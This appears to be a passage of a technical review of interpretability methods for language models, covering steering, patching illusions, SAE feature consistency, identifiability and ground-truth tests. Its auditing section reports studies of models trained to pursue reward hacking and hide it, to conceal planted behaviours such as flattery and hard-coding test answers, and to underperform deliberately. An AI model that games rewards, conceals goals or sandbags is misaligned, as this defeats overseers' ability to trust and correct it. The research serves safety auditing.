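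Che and Li then changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to about the 95th percentile of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than on any unaltered input, raised the share by 12 points. The test can detect effects within the natural range, because setting a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points. The published steering result is real, but it mostly describes the model's behavior at latent values that do not occur on unaltered inputs.

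*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from two independent measurements of SAE latents. The first was how much each latent changed when researchers edited an image to give the car a reason to stop. The second was how much the car braked when they amplified the same latent. Latents that responded to the edits also tended to produce the expected braking, although the comparison covers only the latents that responded most to each edit.

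### Selectivity

An intervention is selective if it changes the intended behaviour much more than other behaviours. (This is broader than the selectivity of a probe.) Deng and colleagues checked selectivity by comparing the damage to French with the damage to other languages. Most steering demonstrations omit this kind of comparison. If a researcher reports only that the model talks about bridges more often, readers can't tell whether it has also become worse at arithmetic.

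The control from the previous section, an equally large random change, shows whether the choice of feature matters, but not whether the effect is the intended one. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, illustrates the difference. Vicentino looked for known-name and unknown-name latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than Gemma 2 2B. The best single latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a plain linear probe and 0.859 for a difference between averages. The 95% intervals for the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. The latent may be easier to interpret than the probe, but it is no better at separating known from unknown names.

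Steering was meant to make the model decline questions when it did not know the answer and answer them when it did. Steering with the single latent had no effect on this. Vicentino then ablated 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating 200 random latents. But when another model checked the answers about known names, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero, so the ablation had made the model invent more answers. The random control showed that these 200 latents were special, but finding out what they did required checking the answers.

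### Sufficiency and use

To find out what a feature does in normal operation, Che and Li use pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as a question about an unknown film and one about a known film. They copy the feature's value from one input to the other and report the effect as a share of the natural difference:

installation = (behaviour after copying in the value − behaviour before) / natural difference

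If installation is 1, copying the feature's value from the input with the behaviour to the one without it is enough to reproduce the whole difference. Removal copies the value in the opposite direction and measures how much of the difference disappears. A third test, called rescue, disturbs an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores only the feature. If the behaviour comes back, the effect of the disturbance must have passed through the feature.

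| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural, 147 latents, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known or unknown name, direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known or unknown name, direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

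The first row shows a successful result. The 147 latents, spread over six places in the network, account for nearly all of the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are", and the test used nouns that were not used to select the latents. For the two published Gemma latents, none of the installation and removal effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The Llama direction is almost enough to make the model decline a question, but removing it changes very little. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The location of the edit also matters. In the refusal experiment, removing the direction at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. A small effect from removing a feature in one place is therefore weak evidence that the network does not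 use it.

### Patching along a direction the network does not use

Copying a natural value seems to avoid the problem of extreme steering, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can mislead too. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, x, is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, but no later part of the network reads it. The second, y, affects the output but is always 0. A researcher patches from a French text, (1, 0), into an English one, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The values along this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the result is

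(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now y is 1, and the output changes. Patching x alone would have had no effect because the rest of the network doesn't use it, and patching y alone would have replaced 0 with 0. Patching the combined direction changes the output because x carries the information and y affects the output. The network never uses this direction in normal operation, and no text produces the activations (0, 1).

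Patching can produce exactly the right output even when it targets the wrong activations. Makelov and colleagues describe a small network that turns an input n into three activations, (n, 0, n), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals n. Patching from the input 1 into the input −1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives the activations (0, 1, −1). The output is then 2 − 1 = 1, the same as if the researcher had patched the third activation, which normally carries the input to the output.

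They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John going to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". They trained two directions so that patching along either one would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. One was in a block of neurons in layer 8 that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

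| What they patched | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later layers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the activations of every neuron in the block did not weaken the preference, but copying the activation along one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. Dropping the part of that direction that later layers cannot read eliminated most of the effect, as expected if the direction, like (1, 1)/√2, combines a part that later layers cannot read with one that they can. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

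Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how the network represents information, since activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also point out that a good direction can fail the test. In the three-activation network, the third activation is the right one to patch. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part without rescaling it keeps only 20% of the effect. The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading direction. If both parts are rescaled to length 1, each keeps the full effect. With or without rescaling, the test does not single out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in this example are artificial, because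 rotating the three activations can swap the roles of the two directions.

The reply also disputes the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% of predictions that flipped as a failure to find anything, and they show that the other measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with effects of this size would together change the prediction.

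The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, predictions switched as intended about 70% of the time for the residual stream and 4% for the block of neurons. The groups still disagree about how often misleading directions occur in real networks, and whether a pathway that only an intervention activates counts as a discovery about the network. Such a pathway may show what the network could do, but a claim that the network uses a feature is about normal operation, where (0, 1) never occurs. Makelov and colleagues' warning applies to such claims even if their test is imperfect.

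Che and Li made their own edits in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. They still caution that even when one feature has a natural value, the combination of all the activations may not be natural.

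## Whether repeated runs and different methods find the same features

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If its latents reflect the network and not just one training run, an SAE trained on the same network from another seed should find them again. Regnault made the same check on thermometers of the same type, and researchers can do it without knowing what any latent means.

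### Comparing two lists of latents

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. To find out which latents correspond, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one list and every direction in the other. For directions of length 1, it is

cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The French and recipe directions in the toy SAE, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Researchers then look for the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds it without trying every possibility. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these similarities:

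| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The best matching is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.30. A2 is closer to B3 than to B2, but pairing A2 with B3 would leave A3 with B2 and lower the total to 2.05.

Researchers may report the share of matched pairs that pass a similarity threshold or the mean similarity of the matched pairs. Here, two of the three pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, a share of 67%, and the mean similarity is 0.77. If each latent in the first SAE is instead matched to its nearest neighbour, even when another latent has the same match, all three pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a nearest-neighbour count and a stricter one-to-one count for this reason. In large dictionaries the two matching rules usually produce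 nearly the same result, but the choice between a share and a mean matters a great deal.

### Two studies of the same question

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They matched latents between SAEs twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same counterpart both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

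Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, had 42% of their latents in common. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for SAEs with more latents and increased with longer training.

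Some of the latents without a counterpart were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and activated on characters inside longer words. So a single run can miss latents that people would find easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the network's features.

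Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that this is too pessimistic. They measured the mean similarity of matched decoder directions, ignoring sign, and reached 0.80 on the same Pythia model. Their best results came from TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
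|---|---|---|
| Result | 42% of latents shared | Mean similarity of 0.80 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training data | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Activations | Output of the sixth block of neurons | Residual stream at layer 8 |

Some of the difference is due to the measure. If 42% of matched pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.3, the mean would be 0.57, a higher figure for the same two SAEs. But in Song and colleagues' data, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their latents did recur more often. Their dictionaries were half the size, and they picked the settings that gave the highest agreement for each kind of SAE, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical SAE achieves. The amount of training data should have lowered their agreement.

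A test on artificial data shows how an oversized dictionary can lower agreement between runs. Song and colleagues built activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs scored 0.95 when matched against the true features, but only 0.77 when two runs were matched against each other. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could stand for the same feature, and the choice varied between runs. Disagreement between two runs therefore doesn't show that either has missed the true features.

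On Pythia, agreement also depended on how often a latent was active. Matched pairs had a mean similarity of 0.51 among the rarest latents and 0.96 among the most common. Similar directions usually had similar labels. A language model rated how close in meaning the two labels in each pair were, giving an average of 8.3 out of 10 to pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 to pairs below about 0.11.

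Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs because work with latents already depends on it. If a group labels thousands of latents, or steers a model with one, others can reuse or check the work only if their own SAE contains the same latents. Song and colleagues answer the objection that exploratory research doesn't need such agreement by saying that claims about causes or safety do.

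### Which latents recur

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with the older sum penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The largest comparison is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares SAEs with about the same number of active latents.

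| Kind of SAE | Stable | Unstable | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| A separate threshold for each latent | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

These numbers match Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Song and colleagues attribute the low score of their sum-penalty SAEs to many rarely active latents, which suggests that the ranking depends on the details of training. Agreement can't be the only goal, since the most stable SAE in the table reconstructed the activations least well. An SAE that kept the same arbitrary directions in every run would be perfectly stable but useless to researchers.

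Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they were active. Substrings, such as a few letters inside a word, appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. More training at first reduced the share of unstable latents, but in the main setting about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

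Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the random baseline described earlier, training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents in these SAEs were stable, although many still had descriptions that scored well. Measuring agreement between seeds can therefore reveal a problem that Heap and colleagues' average interpretability scores did not.

### Whether matching latents do the same job

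Two latents can have the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what latents do, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another seed, and recorded the changes in the network's output, δ and δ′. The error is

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

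where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same way but only half as much has an error of 0.5² = 0.25, so it just passes.

| Network and layer | All matched pairs that pass | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 89% |

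No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, so the successes are not due to chance. But at DINOv2's layer 6, four in ten of the pairs that meet the usual threshold for both encoder and decoder still have different effects. Those SAEs averaged 552 active latents at a time, compared with 76 in the last row, so the figures may be low partly because the SAEs were hardly sparse. Li also trained each SAE on only 4,000 images.

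Running the rest of the network for every ablation takes a lot of compute. Li found that comparing what two latents add to the activations at their own layer predicts the outcome for about 99% of pairs. This comparison depends on where and how strongly the latents are active as well as on their directions.

### Different methods and different networks

Agreement between different methods should be stronger evidence than agreement between runs of one method with different seeds. To show that two methods agree, researchers have to compare the directions they found or the effects of those directions, because different directions can get equal scores. In *AxBench*, linear probes and well-chosen SAE latents were about equally good at detection but not at steering, so they had probably not found the same direction.

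Researchers also have to check that the methods they compare are independent. Some had matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection used for that work had started from the same seed. Some of the apparent agreement between layers may therefore have come from the shared starting weights.

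Comparing two separately trained networks is harder, because neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other. Cosine similarity between the two networks' directions is therefore meaningless, so researchers run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations. In an early study, which Li summarises, some neurons matched a single neuron in the other network, while others matched only as groups. Researchers have more recently trained one SAE on several vision models at once, which gives the models a common list of latents. This makes the models easier to compare, but the common list isn't independent evidence that they have the same features, because the method forces them to share it.

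### When the activations allow several answers

Two runs can find different features because training stopped at different imperfect solutions. Paulo and Belrose favour this explanation because the loss that SAE training minimises has many local minima. There may also be no single right answer. Recovering directions from activations is not always identifiable, meaning that the data and stated assumptions do not always single out one answer.

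Take a network with two neurons, one equal to the amount of French in a text and the other to how much it resembles a recipe. The network's own directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A text with activations (3, 1) is 3 of the first original direction plus 1 of the second. It is also

2.83 × (1, 1)/√2 + 1.41 × (1, −1)/√2 = (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1)

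Both descriptions are exact, as they are for every other text and angle, so you can't tell from accurate reconstruction which directions the network uses. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can also store features along directions that are rotated away from the neurons but still perpendicular to each other. Every neuron then responds to several features, even without superposition.

Sparsity can break the tie. The table shows how much of each direction three texts need.

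| Activations | Original directions | Rotated directions |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), French only | 3 and 0 | 2.12 and 2.12 |
| (0, 2), recipe only | 0 and 2 | 1.41 and −1.41 |
| (2, 2), French recipe | 2 and 2 | 2.83 and 0 |

If most texts are either French or recipes but not both, the original directions need only one nonzero value per text, while the rotated ones need two. (An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it would need another latent for the −1.41.) A method that favours few active latents will then find the original directions. But if most texts are French recipes, like the one in the last row, the same method will favour a single "French recipe" direction. Sparsity therefore identifies the network's features only if they are themselves sparse and do not usually occur together.

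Song and colleagues use a theorem that gives conditions under which two SAEs must learn the same directions, apart from order, sign and scale. It assumes that both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly with k active latents, that the data contain enough different combinations of active latents, and that no two different lists of latent values, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activations. The theorem applies even to dictionaries with more directions than neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine this kind of result with a proof that networks trained to classify inputs recover the underlying features up to a linear mixture, which sparse methods could then undo.

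Real SAEs do not meet the theorem's conditions. The TopK SAEs in the table above left about 11% of the variation unexplained. The number of examples that the theorem uses is also enormous:

n = k × C(d, k)²

where d is the number of latents and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 latents with 3 active, n is 940,800. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough, and Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered 16 artificial features with a score of 0.97 from 50,000 examples. But the theorem does not guarantee that an SAE trained on a language model has found the only possible answer.

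Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the rotation problem in practice. The unstable latents of one run lay in nearly the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. To test whether ambiguity alone could cause this, they created 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could find the plane but not the directions within it. Ambiguity alone can therefore produce unstable latents, though the experiment doesn't show that it explains all of them.

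### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Explanations of whole computations have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test nearly every explanation. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

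The researchers first searched for circuits by running each part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the recorded activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activations could represent each intermediate step. They tested each match by patching a step's value and checking that the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm's would. In total, 159 matches passed every time, including at least one for each algorithm.

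The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

Not all of these explanations differ in an interesting way. With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits overlap heavily, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, far fewer than a language model, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Still, the study shows that thousands of explanations can pass even a perfect version of the usual tests, so a researcher who stops at the first success would miss the rest.

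### Matching any algorithm to any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when researchers are allowed to transform the activations before patching them. In the earlier task, the model has to work out that John gave the milk to Mary. One proposed algorithm for this task has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB.

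1. The researcher trains an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activations h into new coordinates φ(h), and reserves some of the coordinates for the variable.
2. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another sentence.
3. The inverse, φ⁻¹, turns the result back into activations, and the network carries on.
4. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

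If φ is linear, it is essentially a rotation, and the test patches along directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. The most important conditions are that different inputs never produce identical activations and that every layer can lead to every possible answer. Under these conditions, φ can act as a lookup table. The activations identify the sentence, so φ can look up the value the algorithm would assign to it, and after the swap it can supply activations that lead to the required answer. A perfect map can therefore exist even if the network doesn't compute the variable.

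The experiments included networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly at every size tested. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. A map that relies on recognising particular names fails such a test, so researchers can use new names to detect some of the false matches.

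### What researchers can still claim

One reply is to restrict the mappings, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to believe the network represents the feature linearly. The restriction stops φ from acting as an arbitrary lookup table, but it relies on an assumption about the network that the test cannot then confirm. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may learn part of the task themselves. Researchers had the same debate about probes, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were one response. Restricting the map is most convincing if researchers also test the map on new kinds of input and on an untrained network.

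Another reply is to accept that several decompositions can be valid. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation, not as the true features. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If a latent is only meant to help detect French text, it does not matter that another SAE would divide the activations differently. This reply works less well for claims that something is absent. If about a third of the latents from one run appear in none of eight other runs, failing to find a deception latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the network does not represent deception.

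Researchers can also limit their claims to what the runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained an SAE starting from those. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its latents were more stable. When individual latents differ between runs but their subspace recurs, researchers can make claims about the subspace instead. However, limiting claims in this way is most likely to exclude rare features, and a feature for deception might well be rare.

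Even a latent that appears in every run may not be one of the network's features, because runs that differ only in their seeds share the same data and sparsity objective. If most of the texts in the two-neuron example were French recipes, every run could learn the combined direction, a single latent that mixes two of the network's features.

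## Tests on networks where the answer is known

Agreement between runs can't show which features a network really has. Researchers therefore sometimes build or alter a network so that it contains a known feature, algorithm or behaviour, called the ground truth, and then check whether a method finds it.

Failure in such a test is usually easier to interpret than success. If a method misses a feature that researchers planted, they have little reason to trust it on the features a network learns in ordinary training. If the method finds the planted feature, that may be only because the feature was simpler than learned ones, or easier to separate from everything else in the network.

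### Toy models with chosen features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns swapped. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so researchers can read the true directions from the weights. Superposition appeared when the features were rare enough. With five features and two numbers, for instance, the directions can form a regular pentagon.

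Call the five features A to E, going around the pentagon, and choose the length of the directions and the offset b so that the network rebuilds any single feature with a value of 1 exactly. As with French and code sharing one number, the output is wrong when two features occur together:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
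| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, A and C have both disappeared, and the network outputs B, which was absent.

To test an SAE, researchers train it on h and compare its decoder directions with the columns of W. But a close match doesn't guarantee that a latent activates when it should. Suppose the true direction for French is (1, 0), and a latent has the decoder direction (0.92, 0.39), a cosine similarity of 0.92. If its encoder computes 0.2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, a purely French text with activations (1, 0) gives −0.3, which becomes zero, so the latent is inactive on text it should respond to. Ablating it there would change nothing, although steering with its direction would add French. Li found a similar mismatch between direction and effect when comparing SAEs trained with different seeds.

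In a toy model, researchers can directly test whether a latent matches a known feature. They turn on that feature alone, check whether the latent activates, then ablate the latent and check whether only that feature disappears from the output. A latent that passes has the right causal effect as well as the right direction.

Researchers usually build toy models on the same assumptions that an SAE makes, such as that features are rare and independent and that they add up. Success in a toy model therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Toy models are more informative when researchers deliberately break an assumption, as Gerasimov and colleagues did by putting 20 features in a single plane.

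### Networks that run a known algorithm

A toy model has known features but does little computation with them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. One such program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An early component marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. An attention head, a component that combines information from different positions, then averages the marks. For the input "x a b a", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the output at the last letter is 1/4. A method for finding circuits should pick out only these two components.

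However, compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. Most of them are zero, and Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions, perpendicular to those of the others, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this with InterpBench, a collection of networks that they trained to follow known algorithms. Their training rewards correct answers and also uses activation patching. In the example above, researchers would replace the marks for "x a b a" with those for "x x a x". The algorithm would then give 3/4, so the network is trained to give 3/4 too. Training also penalises the network if patching a component outside the intended circuit changes the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but researchers still know which component does what.

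A method that succeeds on these networks can locate an algorithm confined to particular components. Ordinary training doesn't confine computations in this way, so the same computation may be spread over many components or duplicated. InterpBench also uses patching tests to establish its ground truth, which may favour methods that search for circuits by patching. Because the components are whole attention heads or blocks of neurons, these networks test claims about circuits better than claims about single directions.

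### Language models with a hidden behaviour

Marks and colleagues (2025) planted something much harder to define, a hidden objective, in a language model. They trained the model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four separate teams of people who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another audit, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

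Four teams are too few to compare methods, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had AI investigators examine 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected results. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it and with conversations that demonstrate it. For each behaviour and planting method, they trained one model not to confess by having it imitate evasive answers, and another by a method that also penalised confessions.

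The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and another model judged whether any was right. The table shows some of the results over all 56 models, with 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
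| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the network's internals. All three relied on an auxiliary model to write varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat. SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

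SAEs did help in one case. Some models argued against proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one group of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government helped the investigator choose questions. Having the model continue plain text revealed the behaviour in 15 runs. For the hard-coding behaviour, some latents related to the format of programming-contest problems were a good clue, but investigators asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

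An audit score therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. It is also weak evidence about whether any particular feature label is right, since an investigator can find a behaviour using a mislabelled latent or miss it despite a well-labelled one. Success shows that a tool helps people or AI agents learn something true about a model, but it doesn't establish a specific claim such as "this latent represents deception".

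### Asking a model about an injected concept

In concept injection, researchers leave a network's weights unchanged but add a chosen state to its activations for part of a conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method to test whether models can report on their own activations. If they could do so reliably, asking them would be an easy way to get more evidence about features.

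1. The researcher computes a direction for bread from the activations at the end of "Tell me about bread", minus the average for the same request with other words.
2. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and that they do so on some trials.
3. The researcher adds the direction to one layer and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
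4. Another model judges the answer. To count as a success, it must be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept, and it must report the injection before it mentions the concept.

The last condition matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections also did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. So some of its reports did depend on its internal state, but most injections produced no successful report. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

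Other researchers repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of Gemma 3 27B. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped injecting it before asking the model about it. The last two rows of the table give the average probability of "yes" in the *Latent Introspection* experiment, and the other rows give the share of answers that reported an injection.

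| Model | With injection | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before it was trained as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, asked plainly | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, after a text on how introspection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |

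The false-alarm rate is as important as the detection rate. The unfinished Gemma model reported about 40% of injections, but its rate of such reports was slightly higher when there were none, so its answers did not show whether an injection had occurred. Prompting and training change the results greatly, so a model's denial that anything was injected is hard to interpret. A prompt's effect can also reverse between models, as when the text that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

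### What the reports track

An injection may simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias fully explained the extra "yes" answers in Llama 3.1 8B, where injections had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Larger models pass that control more often, but Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one. In many layers, Qwen3 235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, 29% of its coherent answers to another question said that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than this, so the bias doesn't explain all of those reports at those settings.

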